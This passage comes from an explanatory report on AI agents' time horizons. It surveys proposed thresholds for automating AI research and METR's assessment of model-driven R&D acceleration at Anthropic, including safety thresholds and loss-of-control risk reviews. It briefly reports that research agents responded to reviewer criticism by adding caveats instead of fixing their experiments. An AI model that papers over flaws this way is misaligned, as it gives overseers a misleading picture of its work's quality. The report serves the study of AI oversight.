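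These tests isolate one skill, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write a publishable paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

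The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. Both used less than half of their model budget, and both papers broke the conference's formatting rules. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failures.

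The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study also sets a higher standard than the job of an entry-level researcher, who wouldn't usually have to produce a conference paper alone in six days. A supervisor could have told the agent on the second day that its data set was too small.

It isn't clear how much a supervisor would have helped, though. AI reviewers gave the agents feedback that raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. A junior researcher who kept doing this would be hard to manage, even if they wrote competent code.

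### A junior researcher's week

How much the weak spots matter depends partly on how researchers spend their time. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They generally saw writing code for prototypes, debugging, and monitoring training runs as easier to automate. They were divided or unsure about planning experiments in detail, making programs more efficient, and organizing large training runs. They thought choosing research directions and interpreting results would be harder to automate.

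Some researchers' descriptions of their work implied that agents able to implement experiments and fix errors could take over half of their working hours. Others expected much less, and one called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. High-level planning took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's success.

Owen did not measure hours, and the participants were not all junior, so any breakdown of an entry-level week is a guess. The breakdown below gives half the week to coding, in line with the more optimistic accounts. It assumes that the job requires a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent success in every kind of work. It also assumes that the horizon starts at METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months.

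| Kind of work | Hours per week | Assumed horizon compared with METR's | Months until it reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiment code | 20 | the same to 20 times longer | 0 to 2 |
| Improving efficiency, running experiments | 8 | the same | 2 |
| Detailed planning, reading, communication | 8 | 2.5 times shorter | 7 |
| Interpreting odd results, proposing ideas | 4 | 30 times shorter | 20 |

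The factor of 30 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a horizon for judgment. Under these assumptions, agents could do 90 percent of the week's work within seven months, but the whole job only after 20 months. If judgment improves half as fast as the rest, agents would need 39 months before they could do the last four hours of work.

Averaging horizons across kinds of work hides how rarely an agent would complete the hardest kind. If the coding horizon is 20 times METR's, the average horizon weighted by working hours is about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. But with the slope of 0.7 used earlier, the same agent would complete a 40-hour assignment of the hardest kind about 2 percent of the time.

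The parts of a project also depend on one another. Suppose a project needs correct code, experiments and interpretation, and an agent gets these right 95, 90 and 30 percent of the time, respectively. It succeeds 26 percent of the time. Perfect code would raise this to only 27 percent, but interpreting results correctly 60 percent of the time would raise it to 51 percent. A benchmark that mostly tests coding would mainly measure the improvement in code, even though it barely affects the project's chance of success.

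Owen's interviews are also from 2024. Researchers' work shifts toward whatever agents do badly, so a model could keep improving at 2024 tasks without getting much closer to replacing a researcher in 2026.

A company may be able to work around agents' poor judgment, however. Greenblatt got agents to complete parts of fairly straightforward safety projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, often by having them run far more experiments than a person with better judgment would need. He also thinks much AI progress comes from fairly unremarkable research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed up progress a lot while people supplied the ideas. The hardest part of a junior researcher's week can therefore delay the full replacement of junior researchers for years while delaying a large acceleration of research much less.

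## Proposed answers to how long a horizon is enough

Since 2025, people have proposed required horizons ranging from 40 hours to about 130 years of one person's working time. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about AI, but people also chose different success rates and had different jobs in mind. Each proposal also has to combine the easy and hard parts of a researcher's week into a single number. METR has only named a length it considered too short.

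### Twenty hours as too short

In November 2025, METR assessed whether models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and estimated how far that could plausibly rise:

1. It resampled its data many times, a method called bootstrapping. Each resample produced a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
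2. In each resample, it extended the growth forward from that horizon, but dated the horizon 60 days before the model's release. OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally for that long.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, so that only one projection in 40 was higher.

For April 2026, this gave 13 hours 25 minutes, five times the measured horizon. Counting the 60 days, OpenAI's models would have had about seven months to reach it, so their horizon would have had to double every three months. METR thought most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours unless OpenAI made an algorithmic breakthrough or increased its computing power unusually fast.

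METR made further assumptions to judge what a 20-hour horizon would mean for research. It listed tasks that it estimated would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Agents with a 20-hour horizon would probably still fail at least half the time on these tasks. METR expected the agents' 80 percent horizon to be about a quarter as long, so they would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks such as building an expert player for a new board game.

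METR also treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents can do in practice. Agents of the time could solve many hour-long programming tasks but could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. METR concluded that such agents were unlikely to provide a tenfold speed-up, because a speed-up that large leaves people almost no time to review code.

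This reasoning assumes that benchmarks overstate ability, so a short horizon is evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research, but a long one is little evidence that it can. The assumption also fails for some work, since Greenblatt later estimated that horizons on easily verified software tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite.

Horizons near 20 hours were also hard to measure. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any model on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without seven problematic tasks. METR might therefore have had trouble recognizing a model that had a 20-hour horizon.

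OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of six and a half hours, well within the projection. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which the projection did not cover, reached 12 hours the same month, and by November the best public models had passed 20 hours. These results remove only one reason for ruling out that AI makes researchers ten times as fast, and don't show that it does.

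### Forty hours

Anthropic instead converted hours into scores on individual tasks. In its kernel test, it treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. This kind of conversion allows a model to be compared with an expert's week of work using one result on one task, without fitting a curve to hundreds of tasks.

Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up, but it isn't clear how many hours of expert work that represents. Multiplying 40 hours by 427/300 gives 57 hours, but the last improvements to a program are often the hardest to find, so an expert might need much longer. Anthropic did not conclude from the kernel result that the model could do a junior researcher's job, and relied on its staff survey instead.

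One result on a 40-hour task is weak evidence even about other 40-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 beat the kernel target but fell short on the compiler, which Anthropic also rated at 40 hours. This is unsurprising, because by METR's fitted curve it should succeed on about a third of 40-hour tasks. The kernel task also suits agents unusually well, because they can measure the speed of each version and keep the changes that make it faster.

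At least one researcher at a leading AI company has used a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours as a milestone. The researcher was one of 25 interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The researcher assumed, for planning purposes, that the horizon would double every four months, and said of reaching 40 hours, "Maybe we need another five doublings." That would take 20 months, until spring 2027. Growth has since been slightly faster, and METR's November figures suggest the horizon will reach 40 hours in early 2027.

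The researcher described the 40 hours as a benchmark that others had listed, and didn't derive it from an analysis of the job. Participants in four of the 25 interviews used task length to track progress toward automated research, from tasks of one or two hours to projects of 40 hours or more. Anthropic's staff had said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity, which gives some support to a working week as a minimum. But their complaint was partly about the ambiguity, and a 40-hour horizon on well-specified tasks would not show that a model can handle it.

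### Six weeks or ten years for a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to derive a required horizon. It accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working at that speed.

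A superhuman coder has to implement experiments but not choose them, so it needs less judgment than an entry-level researcher. However, it must be much faster and have a command of every specialty in the company. The forecasters handled speed and cost separately, so the required horizon only has to be long enough to indicate that AI can code as well as all of the company's programmers combined.

Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80 percent success rate. An AI with the same mix of skills as people would need slightly less than 50 percent, partly because METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts. The models of 2025 had much more uneven skills and might have needed more than 90 percent to cover all the work. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven than those models, so they chose 80 percent, which METR already reported.

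Lifland first considered real coding work, measured by how long it takes the best people with strong incentives. He thought an AI that could fairly consistently complete six-month tasks (about 1,000 working hours) should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon under a week was highly unlikely to be enough.

He then converted this into a horizon on METR's task suite. METR's tasks lack some difficulties of real projects, especially poor feedback, and its baseliners are slower than top engineers who know the code. Both make measured horizons too long, so he raised the requirement. METR also scores some tasks more harshly than an employer would, which is a reason to lower it. His final estimate was ten working years, 20 times his figure for real work, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years.

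Jurkovic estimated about six weeks, or 250 hours, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years. He pointed out that the human baseliners had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might surpass people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. METR, however, considers the 90-minute figure artificially low. Jurkovic also thought a one-month horizon on METR's scale would probably let AI automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues, which is an easier target than doing all the coding.

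The two requirements differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. How much this matters depends on the shape of the growth curve. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months:

| Growth from March 2025 | Time to six weeks | Time to ten years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months | 28 months |
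| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months | 8 months |

In the accelerating case, all future doublings take a total of 45 months, so even a required horizon of a million years could not delay the superhuman coder beyond that. Lifland gave this case a 45 percent chance and Jurkovic 40 percent. The forecast therefore depended at least as much on whether growth would accelerate as on the required horizon. In a May 2025 revision, Lifland made acceleration more likely at longer horizons instead of fixing its probability at the start.

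### Counting the gaps in months

Lifland gives more weight to another method from the same forecast. It starts with a modest requirement, an 80 percent horizon of roughly two to four weeks on coding projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests. It then estimates how many months of further progress it would take to close each remaining gap between those projects and real work. Lifland and Jurkovic also asked forecasters from FutureSearch for estimates. The table gives everyone's median estimates, in months at the 2024 rate of progress.

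| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

This makes it easier to see what people disagree about. The professional forecasters allowed three times as long as Lifland for vague goals and almost three times as long for anything he might have overlooked.

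It can also draw on some data. To estimate the effect of missing feedback, Jurkovic compared messier and cleaner tasks in METR's suite. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded about 60 percent of the time. Models had passed that level on cleaner tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. He settled on three months because he expected an AI that could handle very long projects to have closed about half of the gap.

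The forecast drew a lot of criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal thought most of the problems remained after Lifland's revision. One objection was that the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but then used their own judgment to predict when AI would reach the top scores. The forecasters defended using judgment to adjust a fitted curve.

Other critics argued that people are bad at listing what an AI still lacks, and that new gaps appear once it has closed the known ones. This is a good reason for a large "anything else" allowance. It is also a problem for a single required horizon, which includes the same allowance without showing its size.

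### A lower bar and a wider range

In December 2025, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Its main coding milestone is the "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast. If brought back to the present, this AI would be as productive on its own as the company's human coders would be without AI.

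The new model also limits the required horizon to estimating how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) an automated coder needs. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises gradually with effective compute and reaches 100 percent at the estimated level. Estimates of how much AI helps coders today set an earlier point on this curve. A longer required horizon therefore delays partial automation as well as full automation.

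The required horizon is still a guess, as the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges. Lifland estimated it at about 130 working years. Kokotajlo wrote that he was unsure whether an 80 percent horizon of one month would be enough or one of 100 years would be needed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he lowered his requirement from three years to one after the release of Opus 4.6.

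According to the AI Futures Project, the two disagree partly about tasks that many people do in parallel. A project that takes 65 programmers two years contains 130 years of work. An AI that had to do it as a single task would need a 130-year horizon, but if many copies could divide the project as the programmers did, none would need a horizon longer than two years. Much of the gap between one year and 130 may therefore come from how the work is counted. The higher figure has little relevance to an entry-level researcher's job, since such a researcher is never responsible for 130 years of work.

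In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt wrote that AI research might start speeding up substantially once models completed one-month tasks 80 percent of the time. But he expected full automation of research engineering to take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research to take another three to 18 months.

At the 170-day doubling time Greenblatt expected, his two-year delay equals 4.3 doublings, which would lengthen a one-month horizon to about 20 months of work. That falls between Kokotajlo's old and new requirements. Greenblatt avoids giving such a figure because he thinks horizons beyond one month at 80 percent reliability no longer have a clear meaning and are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice.

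### From tasks to a whole job

All these estimates rely on some version of the same argument:

1. The job consists of tasks, each of which takes a person a certain amount of time.
2. An AI can do the job once its horizon covers the longest task the job requires.
3. A horizon measured on a benchmark also holds for the tasks in the job.

If all three premises are true, an AI can do the job once its horizon, measured at a suitable success rate, is as long as the job's longest task.

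The first premise leaves out work that has no clear beginning or end. A junior researcher may notice in a meeting that two teams are about to run the same experiment, or learn over several months whose requests can wait. The FutureSearch forecasters expected that AI would need to understand what dozens of colleagues want, which is hard to read and keeps changing. Lifland conceded that he might be underestimating "work that is hard to even describe as 'tasks'".

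A defender can reply that long projects already include this kind of work. Anyone who completes a six-month project in a company has to deal with changing priorities, so an AI that regularly completes such projects must be able to do so too. This is a good reply for real projects, but Kwa writes in his limitations note for METR that all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most tasks that take people months involve collaboration. The problem is smaller for an entry-level researcher, whose seniors divide much of the work into assignments.

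The second premise assumes that a single AI has to do the longest task by itself, but Cotra's idea is that agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might divide up larger projects. Kokotajlo goes further and argues that an automated coder only has to reach what the AI Futures Project calls "escape velocity", where it improves so fast that its horizon always exceeds the tasks it needs to do at the time. Suppose an agent with a one-month horizon starts a project that would take a person a year. At first it only needs to do month-long pieces. If AI improves quickly enough, a successor with a one-year horizon can take over before anyone has to fit the pieces together.

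Lifland wrote that he did not fully understand this argument. The argument may show that AI development could continue without people from some point on, but it doesn't show that the first agent can do the whole job. Dividing the project is itself a long task that the agent may not be able to do, as Cotra concedes.

A company also can't make up for a short horizon by giving the agent more time. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that people can usually do better on a hard task by spending longer on it, while an AI's score levels off if the task is beyond its horizon. The premise is therefore more plausible if it refers to the longest task that can't be split into shorter ones. For a junior researcher, this task is probably much shorter than the longest project they contribute to.

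The third premise has the most evidence against it. Besides the messiness of real work, Kwa's note for METR raises the problem that companies can train models on any task a program can score. To avoid overestimating models at all, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

Task length may not predict whether an AI succeeds. OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and how often models succeeded at it in SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa does not know why it made no difference. If task length has no effect on an AI's success in a type of work, no time horizon can show that the AI is ready for that work.

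Forecasters can compensate for an inflated benchmark by raising the required horizon, as Lifland did with his factor of 20. This doesn't help where task length doesn't predict success or where the job requires a skill the benchmark doesn't test.

### Forecasting without a required horizon

Some researchers doubt that there is a right number. Kwa's example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might or might not need a manager, suggests that the same horizon could be enough for one version of a job and too short for another. A forecasting researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete any threshold is, the less it has to do with the risk it stands for.

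Another difficulty is that a horizon is measured at a fixed success rate, which people don't meet on long tasks either. Lifland and Jurkovic note that an AI could therefore be better than people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Such an AI might do a job better than the current staff without ever reaching the required horizon.

In February 2026, Kwa published a forecast that doesn't use horizons, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He considered horizons too poorly defined to settle how fast they will grow at great lengths. His model has eight parameters instead of 33, and predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, directly from effective compute:

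f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × ln(E / E₅₀)))

E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labor into each of the others. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, for example, they can put in ten times as much.

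Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. With a value of 3, near the middle, the formula gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute, relative to the halfway point | Human labor per remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 73% | 20 times | 3.7 times |
| 90% | 730 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 970,000 times | 100 times |

METR assumes effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 5 and more computing power a factor of 2.6. At that pace, going from 50 to 90 percent automation of AI research would take about two and a half years, and reaching 99 percent would take almost three more. The full model also accounts for automation speeding up research, discoveries getting harder, and compute growth slowing after 2029. Its median date for passing 99 percent is in 2032.

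In this model, AI never suddenly becomes able to do the job. By design, f never reaches 100 percent, so no amount of effective compute would meet a threshold of full automation. Kwa chose this as a conservative assumption, and it suits forecasts of research speed better than forecasts of AI replacing researchers. The model also treats coding and research judgment as a single skill, which hides the parts of the job where agents are weakest.

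Horizons could still help estimate v. Kwa suggests guessing how long the tasks in AI research are, then using measured horizons, perhaps corrected for real work, to estimate how many of those tasks AI can do. He also suggests repeated studies of how much AI speeds people up. Kokotajlo, too, would rather extrapolate that speed-up than a horizon, but he lacks the data.

Such data are hard to collect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up to its developer trial. Some developers declined to take part in the follow-up, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the results probably understated the benefit. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, so the time per task no longer shows how much they get done. For risk assessments, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analyzing how much AI automation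 is accelerating capability growth inside a company.

### The proposals compared

None of the proposals was made specifically for an entry-level researcher. The proposals for coders require more engineering skill and less judgment than that job does. The success rate also matters when comparing proposals, because requiring a given number of hours at 80 percent success is roughly four to ten times as demanding as requiring the same number at 50 percent. The table counts a working month as 160 hours and a working year as 2,000.

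| Who | For what | Horizon | Success rate | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, former checkpoint | Starting to test for the research thresholds | 2 to 8 hours | Not stated | Policy choice |
| METR, 2025 | Ruling out a tenfold speed-up of researchers | Under 20 hours | 50% | Trend projection and judgment about practical ability |
| Anthropic, kernel test | Matching a week of expert work on one task | 40 hours | None, a 300-fold speed-up | Estimate of expert time |
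| Researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues | Tracking progress toward automated research | 40 hours | 50% | None given |
| Cotra | Projects of any size, if agents can divide them | 80 hours | "Reliably" | Argument about dividing work, which she doubts fully holds |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Well-specified coding projects, a first step | 2 to 4 weeks (80 to 160 hours) | 80% | Judgment, with remaining gaps counted in months |
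| Greenblatt | Substantially faster AI research | 1 month (160 hours) | 80% | Judgment, with about two more years to automate research engineering |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 6 weeks (250 hours) | 80% | Comparison with human baseliners |
| Lifland, real tasks | Superhuman coder | 6 months (1,000 hours) | 80% | Judgment about large coding projects |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Automated coder | 1 year (2,000 hours), previously 3 | 80% | Judgment, revised after Opus 4.6 |
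| Lifland, METR's suite | Superhuman coder | 10 years (20,000 hours) | 80% | Six months of real work, adjusted for benchmark differences |
| Lifland, later model | Automated coder | About 130 years (260,000 hours) | 80% | Judgment |
| Kwa | Nearly all AI research | None | None | Share of tasks rises with effective compute |

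## What was observed inside AI companies as horizons grew

During 2026, the best public models passed METR's 20-hour mark and came closer to the 40 hours that some people use as a milestone. They were still far from the year or more that Kokotajlo and Lifland require. Anthropic disclosed enough about its research that year to compare the proposed thresholds with what happened. Most staff who took its surveys doubted that a model could soon replace a junior researcher, but by the autumn its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

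### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company judged Claude Opus 4.6 mainly by the staff survey, in which the final count was zero out of 16.

That count was slightly wrong, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five people Anthropic followed up with never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. The correct count was 15 people who thought replacement less than 50 percent likely and one who had not answered the question.

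METR objected more strongly to the answer scale. Its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40 percent chance of replacement had to tick the same box as one who saw a 1 percent chance. The published result would have been identical if all 15 had privately put the chance at 40 percent, a level few people would find reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people enter any number.

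The survey's framing may also have pushed answers down. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, the safety level it was considering for the model, and told respondents their answers would help decide whether that level applied. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and an employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

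METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, especially about what a model they had hardly used might do with better tooling. This counts against Anthropic's decision to include people who were not heavy users, since they know less about its capabilities.

Despite all this, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own evaluations, examples of the model's mistakes that Anthropic had shared privately, and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original risk report. Its time horizon measurements informed its impression of the model, so the 12-hour horizon was one of several pieces of evidence that helped rule out automation. Evidence from public use isn't available for a model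 that only the developer's own staff can use.

In April, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One said it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it even odds of doing so within three months. In the first answers about Opus 4.6, the equivalent total was five out of 16. Taken literally, these results suggest staff were no more impressed by the new model, although Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the improvement between the two as being as big as several ordinary releases combined. The samples are too small to show anything but a very large change in opinion, and staff may also expect more of a junior colleague once everyone has better tools.

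Another Anthropic test measures how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent on it, and Model 2, which Anthropic built later and kept for internal use, scored 62.8 percent. On Anthropic's index of general capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's other models, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the usual range of general skills because it was meant for research. If so, a general measure could fail to show that a model is unusually useful for building its successor, and a time horizon might too.

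### What eight times as much code implies

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

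In a July note that gave his own view and not METR's, Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research such engineers get done. He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that nothing else had become faster. A standard economic formula then gives

labor uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa finds that the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, such as thinking and planning. If that other work limits progress, extra code is worth little and people would spend less time coding. For them to still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive, perhaps 23 times, and the hours they saved would go into the other work. If code can largely replace other work, people would spend more of their time coding, and a smaller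 speed-up per hour would explain the eightfold increase.

The estimate is more sensitive to how valuable the new code is. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the data were limited. Correcting for that as well lowers the uplift to about two. Kwa settled on an uplift of roughly 2.5 from coding agents alone.

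Kwa accounted for computing power by using Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed is proportional to labor to the power 0.55. Under this formula, a labor uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of 3.5. In April, Anthropic had said that the acceleration was "well short of" a lasting doubling and came mostly from engineering, much less from research judgment. Kwa's higher figure for labor is compatible with Anthropic's statement.

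Staff gave higher figures, with a median estimate in March that AI multiplied their output by four. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if nobody had AI but every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought so large an effect very unlikely.

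METR's trial in early 2025 gives good reason to discount such estimates. Developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than those developers had, so their error is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then studied Anthropic's research much more closely, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people working from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the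 team saw scores for unreleased models but never used those models.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
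| 95% interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it could not publish | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models go into the fit and on the distribution METR assumes for the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the third row better reflects how much the benchmarks can show.

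METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison with those developers' models misleading. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 matters because 1.4 would be a modest acceleration, while 1.9 is close to a doubling.

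Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). From public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace, but the internal models stayed on the steeper trend.

Benchmark scores can start rising faster for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had already begun rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The best models at the time had horizons of minutes, so they can hardly have automated much research. People had found a better way to train models, and they could have done so again in late 2025.

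METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and it thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the first months of the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the remaining speed-up. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

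Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic argued that this information could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

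METR could publish its overall conclusions and mark where redactions mattered, so its assessment is better evidence than a company's own statement. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, though, and its team was not unanimous. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

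In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research considerably, but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version that was less definite. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

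In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

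This is a close call on METR's numbers. Anthropic's policy requires progress to be at least twice as fast as in the past and at least twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 divided by 1.2). If AI's share stays at 80 percent, progress must be about 2.7 times as fast as before to meet the second condition.

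The comparison with past progress is also uncertain. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR noted that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR thought progress might already be three times as fast as before, and the policy lets the company act on what it expects. Zinner's account, in which Anthropic crossed the threshold in November on the basis of a forecast, fits these figures better than a claim that the crossing was measured.

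Much less is known about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is a rough guide to progress across the industry, but it doesn't isolate either company or the effect of AI. If either company had the acceleration METR saw at Anthropic, that could plausibly count as "substantially faster" progress under Google DeepMind's framework, but it would be far from the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Benchmark horizons can't supply the missing information. By Naam's calculation, METR-style horizons were more than 30 times as long as those either company reported for its internal work.

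### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold labor uplift starts from METR's finding and takes four steps:

1. Overall progress is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
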